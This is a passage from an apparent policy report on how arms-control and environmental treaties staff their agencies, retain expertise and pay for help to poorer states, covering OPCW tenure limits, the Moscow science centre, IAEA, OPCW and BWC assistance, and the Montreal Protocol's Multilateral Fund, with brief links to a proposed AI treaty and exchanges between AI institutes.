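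The OPCW avoids most of this problem by employing its experts directly. Under its staff regulations, they may not seek or accept instructions from any government. They may take money from a government only with the Director-General's approval, which he may grant only in exceptional cases.

### Seven years at the OPCW

The OPCW describes itself as a "non-career organisation". Its members decided in 1999 that staff would normally serve at most seven years. A first contract does not normally exceed three years, and the regulations make each extension harder to obtain. The limit applies to nearly all professional staff, but not to language staff or to support staff, whom the OPCW recruits locally.

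The rule took a decade to apply fully because many of the first inspectors had joined in 1997. In 2003, the members set average turnover at one-seventh of the affected staff each year. They let the Director-General keep some people past the limit until the start of 2009, but required everyone over it to leave by the end of that year.

Rotation is meant to spread skill among member states and bring in people who know current industrial practice. It should also help to prevent capture, in which inspectors grow too close to the governments or companies they inspect. This last benefit is less certain because inspectors whose contracts are ending need other jobs, and their most likely employers include the ministries and chemical companies that the OPCW inspects.

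A simple calculation shows both the gain and the cost. Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors who each serve exactly seven years, with departures spread evenly. About 14 leave every year, and average experience is three and a half years. Over 21 years, 300 people pass through the posts, compared with 100 if each stayed for 21 years. But if an inspector needs three years to learn to lead a team, 43 of the 100 are still learning at any time:

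100 × 3 ÷ 7 = 43

If inspectors served 21-year careers, the figure would be 14. With a short limit on service, three times as many people are therefore trained, but the inspectorate is less experienced.

In practice, departures are not spread evenly over time. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) warned that 21 inspection team leaders would reach their term limit in 2023. The pandemic had reduced the number of inspections from 2020 to 2022, so junior inspectors had not gained enough experience to replace them. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) records that 35 inspectors, including the 21 leaders, left at the end of their regular terms in 2023.

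The loss of experience matters more for rare tasks than for routine ones. No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where another state is suspected of cheating. The OPCW still has to be ready for one, so its inspectors practise on live chemical agents in countries such as Slovakia and Serbia. They have also worked on chemical weapons in Syria and elsewhere under special arrangements. An inspector who did that work in 2014 would normally have left by 2021, and a course can only partly replace that experience.

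The members have responded with a series of exceptions.

| Exception | Who qualifies | Extra service | Ceiling | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehiring of inspectors, since 2014 | Former inspectors, if no other qualified candidate is available | Up to three years, after a break | 20 per cent of inspector posts | 2026 |
| Extensions, since 2023 | Staff whom the OPCW needs for continuity | One year at a time, up to three | 10 posts | After three years |
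| Wider rehiring, since 2025 | Former staff who apply for designated posts | Another seven years, once only | 20 posts | 2027 |

The proposal to widen rehiring was the most disputed. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) describes the talks, which the two led as ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama. Most delegations supported modest changes, but some objected that rehiring former staff could further disadvantage under-represented regions, since each returning expert fills a post that might have gone to someone from a country with few staff. The ambassadors dropped the proposal, and the 2023 decision allowed only extensions.

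The Executive Council agreed in March 2025 that the OPCW could rehire former staff. They compete with other candidates, normally after at least three years away, and the Director-General has to consider geographical balance. This seems a reasonable compromise because it keeps most posts open to newcomers and lets the OPCW recover scarce skills, although a person who returns after three years may have missed changes in equipment and procedure.

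It is hard to establish how much expertise the OPCW has lost because of the limit. Its *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2023) summarises an audit of how the organisation recruited and promoted inspectors between January 2019 and November 2022. The auditors rated the process "yellow", meaning that it generally worked but needed some improvement. They made seven recommendations, including on the mix of specialisms and rehiring decisions. They checked procedures and did not measure whether inspections had become worse.

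The Director-General was blunter in OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), reporting that the limit made it difficult to keep the right balance of skills. This affected inspections, the training of new inspectors and the help the OPCW gives member states. He also said that rehiring had a "noticeable positive impact". He is not a neutral judge of a power he had been given, but the member states' decisions support his view. They first authorised the rehiring of inspectors in 2014 and have renewed the authorisation four times.

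Rotation also increases the number of people who could leak secrets. In the calculation above, 300 people would learn how the agency detects cheating, instead of 100. The OPCW's regulations forbid staff to disclose confidential information even after they leave, and each signs a secrecy agreement covering their employment and the following five years (OPCW 2015). The organisation can dismiss a serving inspector who leaks secrets, but to act against a former inspector it depends mostly on the courts and goodwill of the state where that person now lives.

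### The International Science and Technology Center

After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons suddenly had little or no pay. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Western governments urgently wanted to keep these experts where they were, fearing that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea.

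In early 1992 the American, German and Russian foreign ministers proposed a centre that would pay weapons scientists to do civilian research. The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community signed the founding agreement that November. The Russian parliament did not ratify it, so the parties agreed to apply it provisionally, and the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) opened in Moscow in March 1994. A sister centre operated in Kyiv. The American contribution was part of Nunn-Lugar, a wider effort to secure Soviet weapons and materials, named after the two senators who championed it.

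A grant began with a proposal from a team at a former weapons institute, for example to develop a vaccine or clean up radioactive waste. The team's own government had to approve the project, which gave it a chance to protect its secrets. One or more funding governments then chose to pay for it, and a foreign laboratory or company usually joined as a collaborator. The centre paid the scientists directly, so that their institute could not take a share, and the payments were free of tax. The centre's staff could visit the laboratory and audit the accounts.

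These were joint research teams in which most of the experts stayed at home, so no one had to persuade them to return. The foreign partners learned some of what went on inside institutes that had been closed to outsiders, and the scientists made contacts they could use to find other work.

By 2010 the centre had spent more than $800 million on about 2,700 projects involving more than 70,000 scientists and technicians. That is roughly $12,000 a person over 16 years, including equipment and other costs. For most participants, then, the grants supplemented a poor salary for a few years but did not provide a new career.

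Russia announced in August 2010 that it would leave the centre. Its economy had recovered, and officials saw the centre as a relic of a time when their country had needed charity. Some also disliked the access it gave foreigners to sensitive institutes. The founding agreement had only applied provisionally, so Russia could withdraw by giving notice. It allowed existing projects to finish and completed its exit in 2015. The centre moved its headquarters to Astana, Kazakhstan's capital, where the remaining members signed a new agreement in December 2015. It has since worked mainly on nuclear, chemical and biological security in Central Asia and neighbouring regions.

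The move saved the institution but not its original purpose, because most of the scientists it had been created for were in Russia. Full ratification would have made withdrawal slower and more conspicuous. But this kind of arrangement lasts only while the host wants the money or the contacts, and ratification could not have forced a government to keep admitting foreign auditors.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also mentions the centre, in its notes to an article that would let officials monitor the employment and whereabouts of former AI researchers. The draft does not provide grants to give those researchers other work, although such grants were the part of the Moscow model most likely to win their cooperation.

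### Whether the grants kept scientists from selling their skills

Few weapons scientists are known to have sold secrets. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that few had done so by then, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to become traders and handymen. But secret sales are hard to detect, and a single expert could do great damage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives an official's estimate that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated. No one knew how many had gone to countries of concern. The former director of one institute wrote that, desperate for work, he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992.

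Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to find out how many others might be tempted. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, and published the results in 2005. Half of those surveyed had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied and been refused, and 38 per cent had never applied. The survey asked whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. According to the Wilson Center's account, 21 per cent would. The figure was 12 per cent among scientists with Western grants and 25 per cent among the rest. (Two equal halves with those rates would give 18.5 per cent overall, so the published figures probably rest on slightly different groups.)

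Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. With about 300 people in each half, the usual margin of error puts the true difference between 7 and 19 percentage points, though the real margin is somewhat wider because colleagues at the same institute tend to think alike. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball and Gerber's conference summary, adds that grants from Russian sources did not have the same effect. This suggests that contact with Western colleagues mattered as well as money, although Western grants may simply have been larger.

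It is less clear whether the grants caused the difference. Funders chose the recipients and probably favoured scientists with good publications, foreign contacts and other options, who would have had less reason to consider Iran even without a grant. Refused applicants would be a better comparison group than people who never applied, but there were only about 72, and the reported figures combine the two groups.

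The scientists may also not have answered candidly. The ISTC programme paid for the survey that assessed it, and a scientist who hoped for another Western grant had reason not to express interest in North Korea, which could make the grants look more effective than they were. Russia's atomic energy ministry also refused the researchers access to its institutes, so the survey left out the people who had designed nuclear weapons. Among those who answered, scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than their colleagues.

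Above all, the 21 per cent figure measures willingness to consider a job abroad and does not predict how many respondents would emigrate. A respondent could say yes without having an offer, a visa or permission to leave, and without intending to work on weapons. The survey is still useful for comparing respondents with and without grants, provided that both groups understood the question in the same way.

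The economist Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) provides stronger evidence on what grants can do, from a different programme. The financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of about $500, a considerable sum in Russia in 1993, to more than 28,000 scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scientists were eligible if they had published enough articles in leading journals, so Ganguli could compare those just above the threshold with very similar ones just below it. This largely removes the problem of funders choosing the best people. The grants greatly increased publications among scientists near the threshold and made them more likely to remain in science.

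Her result supports the first half of the ISTC's reasoning, that modest sums can keep researchers at work when their salaries collapse. It does not test the second half, that scientists who stay in research will not sell weapons knowledge, because most of the people she studied had none. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that the Moscow grants reduced the danger, but they cannot show by how much.

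### Exchanges between AI institutes

Government agreements to exchange AI specialists have so far been rather general. When the American and British AI safety institutes signed a partnership in April 2024, they said they would explore personnel exchanges. A technology agreement between the two countries in September 2025 again included an exchange of talent between the institutes, but the United States suspended work on that agreement in December 2025 during a wider trade dispute. Neither text sets the number of posts, the length of stay or who pays the staff, so neither government could easily show that the other had failed to deliver.

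The network's joint tests work more like the research teams in the table, since each institute's staff can do their share in their own country. Much expertise has also moved through direct hiring. The British institute recruited senior staff who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which gave it current knowledge of how developers build models. Hiring helps only the institutes that can attract such people.

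Security clearance is a serious obstacle to longer visits. The standard British clearance for access to secret material normally requires about five years' residence in the UK, which foreign visitors rarely have. Close allies can accept each other's vetting, so an American could probably join a sensitive test of hacking skills more easily than a Kenyan. Without such an arrangement, visitors might spend a year on published methods and never see the work that their home institute most needs to learn.

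Visas cause problems even where a treaty covers them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to give OPCW inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. According to the OPCW, by May 2025, 28 years after the convention entered into force, 144 members had issued or promised such visas, or did not require them. Another 29 gave visas for a year or less, and 20 had sent no usable information, which left one member in four short of the requirement. AI specialists on exchange have no comparable right, and a researcher from a rival state may face long security checks or be refused a visa.

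A visitor who tests an unreleased model may learn company secrets, such as how the developer trained it or where its safeguards fail, and may later join a competitor. The developer will therefore want a secrecy agreement before giving access. The OPCW's secrecy period of five years after departure would be long for AI, where many technical details are out of date within a year or two. A shorter period for ordinary commercial information would leave the visitor freer to use the new skills at home, while findings about weapons could remain secret permanently.

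Pay may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Leading developers offer experienced researchers several times what most governments can, and a secondment to a well-known institute makes a specialist more attractive to those developers. If a small institute with ten specialists sends two abroad and one does not return, it loses a tenth of its specialists through a programme intended to strengthen it. The home government could require repayment of the training costs, but a company that wanted the person could easily cover them.

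The Moscow centre suggests a cheaper safeguard for institutes with few staff. A specialist could go abroad briefly to learn a method, then continue the project from home with a salary supplement and access to the host's computers. This would give the specialist a reason to return and let colleagues learn from the work. It would not suit tests on secret material, which usually have to be done inside a secure building.

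## Training and technical help for poorer states

Specialists trained abroad need a laboratory or inspectorate where they can use their new skills, and many poorer states have neither. The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties use nearly the same words to promise help that could fill this gap. The help governments receive when they ask varies much more from treaty to treaty, largely because the nuclear and chemical treaties have large agencies, while the biological treaty has a support unit of four people.

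### Nuclear help under Article IV

Article IV of the NPT calls the peaceful use of nuclear energy an "inalienable right". All parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, scientific information and other things needed for it, and each has a right to take part in the exchange. Those "in a position to do so" must also help to develop peaceful uses, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world".

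The article specifies no agency, sum or procedure. A government that wants specific help usually applies to the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which is based on the agency's own statute and is older than the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, but they can apply too because they are members of the agency. A state therefore does not have to renounce nuclear weapons to get this help, which makes the help a weaker incentive to join the NPT.

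Suppose a country has hospitals and factories that use radioactive sources, but no trained inspectors to check them. Its government and the IAEA will normally have agreed on a Country Programme Framework, a multi-year plan listing what the country most needs from the agency. A national liaison officer collects proposals that fit the plan and sends the agency in Vienna a short concept for a project to train inspectors.

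If the concept looks sound, IAEA staff help the government design the project in detail. The design links each course and purchase to a checkable result, such as ten working inspectors and a visit to every hospital radiation source within three years. A committee of the agency's 35-member Board of Governors reviews the proposals, and the Board approves them for a two-year programme. A government that misses one round may have to wait for the next.

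The Board approves some projects without guaranteed funding, on the understanding that they will start only if a donor comes forward. Even the main fund relies on payments that members are expected, but not legally required, to make. The recipient must also have signed an agreement to use the help only for peaceful purposes and to apply the agency's safety standards.

The IAEA then sends experts, arranges fellowships abroad and buys the radiation meters. The government supplies staff and premises and pays about 5 per cent of the cost of its national projects. The project team reports on progress each year, and the agency's internal evaluators later examine some projects.

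The programme reaches about 150 countries and territories a year through roughly a thousand projects, most of which are not about preventing accidents. Health and farming together receive more money than safety, as one would expect of a programme that follows governments' own priorities.

A 2009 audit of the programme by the US Government Accountability Office found that the IAEA's performance measures did not adequately show what projects had achieved. It also found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all then on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, had received more than $55 million between 1997 and 2007. American officials who screened proposals for weapons risks had usually seen only the titles.

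That audit is old and assessed the programme from the viewpoint of a donor worried about proliferation. But results will probably remain hard to measure. The IAEA can easily count the meters it delivers, but to learn whether inspectors still use them five years later, someone has to go back after the project's budget has closed.

### Nuclear security support centres

MIRI's September 2025 draft treaty names nuclear security support centres as a loose model for some of its joint activities. These national institutions train guards, customs officers, regulators and others who protect nuclear and radioactive material. Many also maintain detection equipment and give scientific advice, for example when police seize an unknown radioactive object.

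Governments announced many of the training centres around the time of the Nuclear Security Summits, leaders' meetings held between 2010 and 2016. Japan opened one in 2010 and South Korea in 2014, and the American-Chinese centre outside Beijing followed in 2016. Since 2012 the IAEA has run a network through which the centres share teaching material and coordinate their courses. In 2023 it opened its own training centre at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where visitors can practise on equipment their countries lack.

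A permanent centre has an advantage over a foreign course because trained people leave their jobs. Suppose that a donor trains 20 inspectors once and that a fifth of those remaining leave each year. The number left after five years is:

20 × 0.8⁵ = 6.6

A centre whose own instructors trained four recruits a year would keep the number at 20. It could also repair the detectors, which the donor might otherwise have to replace.

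The model's weakness is that the host has to pay for the centre every year. Japan, South Korea and China are neighbours, but each built its own centre, and much of the training overlaps. Meanwhile, many poorer states have to send their staff abroad. MIRI's draft would probably reproduce this pattern because it leaves capacity building to voluntary funding, so AI training centres would tend to appear where a rich government wanted to host one.

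### Chemical help under Article XI

Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention repeats the promise of the "fullest possible exchange", here of chemicals, equipment and information. It also requires members to carry out the convention in a way that "avoids hampering" their economic or technological development. The article on the OPCW requires the organisation's staff to give members technical assistance in carrying out the convention. The convention is firmer than the NPT in one respect, because it specifies who has to help and with what.

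A government can ask the OPCW to help it draft a law, train customs officers to recognise controlled chemicals or prepare its declarations. The country's chemists can apply for courses, fellowships and small research grants, and its laboratories can apply for used equipment or a partnership with a stronger laboratory abroad.

The OPCW's proficiency tests give an unusually clear measure of whether help to a laboratory has worked. To gain and keep OPCW authorisation to analyse inspection samples, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and a B in its three most recent tests. A laboratory in a poorer country might start with a course in analytical chemistry, then analyse trial samples and have an authorised partner explain any mistakes, and finally take the official test.

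Few laboratories have completed this path, and for most of the convention's life none in Africa or Latin America held the authorisation. Lack of training was probably not the only reason, since a laboratory also needs expensive instruments, engineers to service them and a government that will pay for both every year. The low success rate is still useful information, because counting certificates of attendance would have made the same programme look much more successful.

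The OPCW opened a Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague in May 2023 to replace an older laboratory and equipment store. More than fifty countries, the European Union and other donors donated the roughly €34 million it cost. The new building lets the OPCW train more visitors in better conditions, though their work afterwards still depends on the laboratory their own government maintains.

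Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention disagree about what Article XI is for. Many developing countries read it as a right to development. They want a plan with concrete commitments, more transfer of chemical technology and an end to trade restrictions between members. Western governments tend to see the OPCW as a disarmament body with a limited budget. They think its help should mainly support compliance, and that Article XI mainly protects legitimate trade and research from interference.

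The wording partly supports both sides. "Avoids hampering" is a duty to refrain from doing something, but "undertake to facilitate" requires some positive effort. Neither phrase entitles a state to a particular factory, grant or course.

In 2011 the members agreed a framework for Article XI that lists kinds of cooperation both camps could accept. Members have agreed most easily on chemical safety, since a course on preventing leaks and thefts at a pesticide plant counts as development for the host and as security for the donor. The framework did not settle the harder argument over industrial technology.

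### Biological help without an agency

Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention closely follows Article IV of the NPT. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint on cooperation under the convention, the Soviet Union and its allies proposed the language in 1971. Non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, then added a duty to cooperate in developing and applying biological discoveries. The change met little opposition, perhaps because the negotiators were focused on disarmament.

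The dispute grew later, as developing countries began pressing for active help. Several delegations, particularly from non-aligned and poorer countries, told the preprint's researchers that capacity building and development are core parts of the convention. One participant described a "grand bargain" in which states gave up biological weapons in return for access to biology for peaceful purposes. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela argue that American sanctions break Article X by blocking medical and scientific supplies. Western governments more often say that help under the convention should focus on deliberate biological threats and on carrying out the treaty. They add that they already give a great deal of help and do not block legitimate trade.

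One specialist interviewed for the preprint went further, arguing that Article X was meant only to stop the treaty from hindering legitimate work. This reading fits the article's second paragraph, which concerns "hampering" development, but is hard to reconcile with the first, under which states able to do so "shall also co-operate" in developing biology for peaceful purposes.

It is harder to decide when a state has broken Article X. If every unmet request were a breach, a single one would put all the members in breach, as the preprint points out. If any help at all were enough, a rich state could comply by holding one workshop. Drafters of a new treaty could avoid both results by requiring states to answer each request by a fixed date and give reasons for any refusal. This would not guarantee help, but the applicant would have clear grounds for complaint if it received no answer or a refusal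 without reasons.

The members came closest to settling the matter in talks on a legally binding protocol, which began in the 1990s. Non-aligned states wanted a Cooperation Committee that would oversee and review assistance. Other governments resisted letting it prescribe new measures or judge whether a state had complied. Negotiators still began to agree on practical subjects such as training, disease surveillance and vaccines.

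The talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the approach, mainly because of its plans for checking compliance. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) notes that one government's refusal could end the talks only because they required consensus, and that several delegates had wanted to continue. Developing countries lost the proposed committee in a dispute that was mostly about compliance checks. Combining assistance and inspection in one treaty gives each side a reason to accept the other's priority, but it also means both can fail together.

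### The assistance database

In 2011 the members decided to set up a database where states could offer or request help. It held 76 requests and 30 offers when researchers examined it for the preprint. They also interviewed 48 specialists from 26 countries between June 2024 and January 2025, and none could name a partnership that the database had produced. Several people who had worked for donor governments knew of no reply to their offers.

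Most of the listed requests concern general capacity or the transfer of equipment and technology, while the offers tend to focus on preventing weapons proliferation and carrying out the treaty. A country that wants a vaccine laboratory may therefore find only a workshop on legislation on offer.

Governments also hesitate to reveal their weaknesses, although only other members can read their requests for help. Some do not know what to ask for. A health ministry may realise that its laboratory rules are poor but not know whether it first needs a lawyer, an engineer or a trainer, and a donor can do little with a request for "help with implementation".

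Some states contact the convention's Implementation Support Unit instead of searching the database themselves. Its staff look through the offers and introduce the state to a possible donor. This has reportedly produced some successful partnerships, but nobody records them in the database, so its number of matches understates the help that states receive. These partnerships suggest that a person who can help a government define its problem is more useful than a better website.

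The members also invited each other to report on their assistance every two years. By 2024 only 12 states and the European Union had done so, along with the Global Partnership, a group of governments that funds work against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Many interviewees did not read the reports regularly or at all.

Publicity helps protect assistance from false accusations. In 2022 Russia alleged that American-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine were violating the ban on biological weapons. Ukraine and the United States replied that the work was legitimate and that they had documented it publicly for years. A government that fears similar accusations may turn down foreign help with a laboratory.

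The interviews probably give a reliable account of how the database works, because donors and officials described similar problems. They are weaker evidence on sanctions and export controls. Participants from every region broadly supported export controls, but the researchers could not interview several of the governments that complain most about these controls. Official figures on refused exports also omit sales that suppliers never attempted because they feared trouble with sanctions.

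### The proposed cooperation mechanism

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to develop a new mechanism for assistance and asked a Working Group to design it. The *Draft final report of the Working Group*, which the group's chair circulated in October 2025, contains a fairly complete plan. The text has changed since, but it still includes the main bodies in that plan.

Suppose a government wants to train staff to detect outbreaks and run a safe laboratory. Under the October draft, it would get advice from the support unit and submit a proposal with aims, a timetable and a budget. A Steering Group of 20 states would compare the proposal with others and check that no other organisation was already paying for the same work. Members could not take part in discussions of their own proposals.

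The Steering Group would combine the proposals it favoured into a single programme. An Advisory Group of all the members would consider the programme for up to a day at their annual meeting, and could approve it only as a whole. The recipient would then sign an agreement with the UN on matters such as visas and customs duties, carry out the project and publish a report.

The single package is meant to stop states from singling out projects in countries they dislike. But the members normally decide by consensus, so one government that objected to one laboratory could hold up every project. CBW Events reported in December 2025 that the annual meetings since 2022 had done little more than set dates for the following year, because Russia's objections over observers had prevented the members from adopting rules of procedure. If that dispute continues, the fund could have money and a list of good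 projects, but the annual meeting might be unable to approve them.

Contributions to the fund would be voluntary. The review conference would set a target, and a state could base its contribution on its share of the UN budget. Assessed contributions would pay only for the Steering Group's annual meeting of up to four days. The draft also encourages recipients to contribute to the cost of a project, in cash or in kind, at 5 per cent for the poorest countries and small island states and 10 per cent for others. On a $200,000 project, that would be $10,000 or $20,000. Contributing may give the government a reason to look after the equipment, but the expense could also deter a ministry with no spare budget.

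The preprint suggests instead that assessed contributions pay for a short list of activities that every member accepts as central to the convention, such as national laws and laboratory security. Voluntary gifts would pay for broader health work, and the mechanism would introduce donors to recipients. The preprint argues that a purely voluntary fund would hardly differ from what exists now unless donors were keen to use it. This is a strong objection to the October draft, although some governments would resist a compulsory payment even for a short list.

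Some donors also worry that a central mechanism would slow help that already reaches states by other routes. The October draft reduces this risk by leaving other cooperation arrangements as they are. But if donors only moved existing projects into the fund, members would gain committees without getting more help. CBW Events proposed judging the mechanism by whether it attracts extra money, and observed that delegates had rarely asked how to design it to do so. It added that many of the amendments came from people who had clearly never worked on a development project.

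### The Working Group in 2025 and 2026

The members had hoped to finish in 2025, the fiftieth anniversary of the convention's entry into force. A plan to adopt the assistance mechanism and one for scientific advice early failed in December 2024. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), the plan had gained wide support before Russia objected that the group's mandate did not allow it. The members discussed assistance for two days at the August 2025 session, which ended without a final agreement.

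The December 2025 session also closed without a final report, though delegates had agreed on about half the text. They still disagreed over whether the fund should include some assessed contributions, CBW Events reported. They also spent part of a morning debating whether the Advisory Group should meet beside the annual meeting or as an item on its agenda, although the same people would attend either way.

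In February 2026, delegates settled the paragraph on cost-sharing but not how much influence donors should have. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a proposal to give observer rights in the Steering Group to states that provide more than 10 per cent of the fund's target, and to other donors that provide more than 20 per cent. Supporters thought donors would give less if they could not see how the group spent their money. Opponents thought the proposal would let the rich buy influence, similar to a complaint developing countries had made about free secondments to the UN.

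By the ninth session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, the dispute had shifted to who could contribute to the fund. The United States objected to text allowing contributions from sources other than member states. Everyone else who spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the Netherlands warned it was unlikely to contribute by itself if the EU, which is not a party to the convention, could not. India pointed out that negotiators had started with a fund based on assessed contributions and had given that up to gain consensus. Developing countries had therefore already conceded guaranteed money and now risked losing some of the voluntary money as well.

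The other main dispute concerned sanctions and transfer controls, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* also describes as deeply contested. India and Norway led small-group talks that reached agreement on a paragraph about restrictions, except for one sub-paragraph. Some small delegations told CBW Events privately that they could not follow all the parallel groups because they often had only one person available. The states that most need assistance may therefore have had the least influence over how it was designed.

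When the August session ended, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93.5 per cent of the text. But the chair had set aside some of the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting, and agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

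The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting that follows should set the dates of the 2027 review conference. A successful report would only recommend the mechanism, and the conference would then have to establish it. The chair therefore wanted decisions that the conference could put into effect at once. Anything that needed further talks might have to wait for the next conference, in 2032.

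### Comparing what a state receives

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles a request | The IAEA's technical cooperation department | OPCW staff, under a duty in the convention | The support unit, which looks for a willing donor |
| Requests met | About a thousand projects, with some approved ones waiting for donors | Courses, grants and equipment, within the budget | 76 requests and 30 offers in the database, and no match that interviewees could name |
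| Staff | About 2,500 in the whole agency | About 500 in the whole organisation | Four, or seven under the October 2025 draft |
| Continuity | Country plans over several years and a two-year programme | Permanent programmes, though most experts leave after seven years | Separate projects that depend on each donor |
| Evidence of lasting skill | Project reports and evaluations, which show delivery better than results | Regular graded tests for laboratories | Individual examples |

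The promises in the three treaties are almost identical, so their wording cannot explain much of the difference. An agency with staff and a regular programme seems to matter more. It can help a government turn a vague need into a project, and it remains after the first donor loses interest. Seven officials would be a real improvement for the biological convention, but it has 189 members, so each official would still serve 27 states.

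The agencies are only part of the explanation, however. Nuclear and chemical inspections gave governments a reason to build large organisations, which could also provide training. States get much of their help with biology from elsewhere, including the World Health Organization, bilateral programmes and charities. A country with no match in the database may still have a laboratory that foreign donors equipped. According to the preprint, one non-aligned delegation told researchers that the effect of assistance mattered more than the channel.

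None of these figures measures the share of requests that succeed. The biological database omits partnerships that states arrange outside it. The IAEA's project list omits weak concepts that staff discouraged before they reached the Board, and attendance figures for a full OPCW course exclude people who could not get a place.

There is even less evidence of lasting skill. The chemical tests come closest to measuring it because outsiders grade a laboratory's current work, whoever trained its staff. But they cover only a narrow technical skill, and a state could pass them while its inspectors and customs officers remained poorly trained. In biology, the preprint's most encouraging example is a government that received help with its yearly declaration under the convention and later taught its neighbours to prepare theirs.

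## Who pays for assistance

The nuclear and chemical agencies can turn requests for help into projects because they have money for staff and equipment every year. Treaties raise such money in three main ways. With assessed contributions, each member owes a share of an agreed budget, and a member that doesn't pay falls into debt. With voluntary contributions, each government chooses how much to give, if anything. A dedicated fund pays for one purpose, often the incremental cost, which is the extra expense to a state of complying with the treaty, net of savings. The fund may collect contributions on a fixed scale, as the ozone treaty's fund does, or rely on pledges, as several climate funds do.

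### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and aerosols. China and India stayed out at first and wanted help paying for substitutes before they joined. Governments agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which opened in 1991, and both countries had joined the protocol by 1992. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2025), a campaign group, calls the fund the first financial mechanism to come out of an international treaty.

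The treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires a mechanism that "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, which is stronger than any assistance clause in the weapons treaties. The word "all" rules out a token contribution, although "agreed" gives donors a say over every item. Developed countries pay according to the UN scale, and their money must be additional to other aid. The Fund also pays for studies that help governments work out what they need. Such studies would have helped the health ministries that did not know what to request under the biological convention.

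The article's final paragraph leaves governments free to make different arrangements for other environmental problems. The United States had insisted that the Fund set no precedent, because talks on a climate treaty were about to begin.

Seven developed and seven developing countries run the Fund through an Executive Committee, which the parties elect each year. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. If all 14 members vote, a proposal needs at least ten votes, including at least four from each group, so four donors or four recipients can block it.

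The members try to reach consensus before voting, and the wider body of parties has also relied on consensus. At preparatory talks in July 2026, the Ozone Secretariat recorded a warning that a vote over a seat on another committee would be the first time in about 40 years that the parties to the protocol had failed to reach consensus. The voting rule probably still matters, because each side negotiates knowing that the other cannot outvote it.

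### From application to payment

A government usually prepares its plan with the World Bank or one of three UN bodies: the Environment Programme (UNEP), the Development Programme or the Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). The Multilateral Fund's staff check the costs, and its Executive Committee, which meets twice a year in Montreal, decides whether to fund the plan. In July 2026 the committee approved $111.3 million for 93 countries and two wider programmes, according to the Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

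In the early years the committee mostly paid for individual factories. It now mostly signs agreements covering a whole country for several years. Each agreement sets a yearly limit on consumption of the chemical and divides the grant into instalments. Before paying the next instalment, the committee checks that the country has stayed within its limit, often with an independent audit of import and sales records. If the country has exceeded the limit, the committee can deduct a set amount for each excess kilogram. The government decides how to cut consumption, for example by converting factories or training repair technicians.

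An invented grant shows how the Fund calculates incremental cost. A refrigerator factory spends $1.2 million on converting to a new chemical. The change saves it $0.3 million in materials and energy over the period that the Fund counts:

1.2 − 0.3 = $0.9 million

The Fund then deducts the share of the factory that belongs to companies from developed countries. If a German firm owns 40 per cent, the grant is:

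0.9 × (1 − 0.40) = $0.54 million

The owners must pay the other $0.36 million. The deduction keeps donors from subsidising a multinational that could cover its own costs. It can also leave a local partner short of money if the foreign owner refuses to contribute.

Much of the argument over a grant is about the savings. Suppose the factory saves $0.1 million a year. If the Fund counts three years of savings, the incremental cost is $0.9 million, but if it counts six, the cost is $0.6 million. Neither period is obviously correct, so the two sides have to agree on one.

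A company might also build a factory in order to be paid to convert it. The Fund sets cut-off dates to discourage this. For example, it has refused to pay to convert factories that installed equipment for the first group of ozone-depleting chemicals after July 1995.

It is harder to know whether a company would have converted anyway. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*, a press release from UNIDO, describes Brazilian companies that paid for further conversions themselves after the funded work. UNIDO presents this as evidence that grants start a wider change, which may well be true, but it could also mean some of those companies needed a smaller grant, or none.

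### What the Fund has achieved

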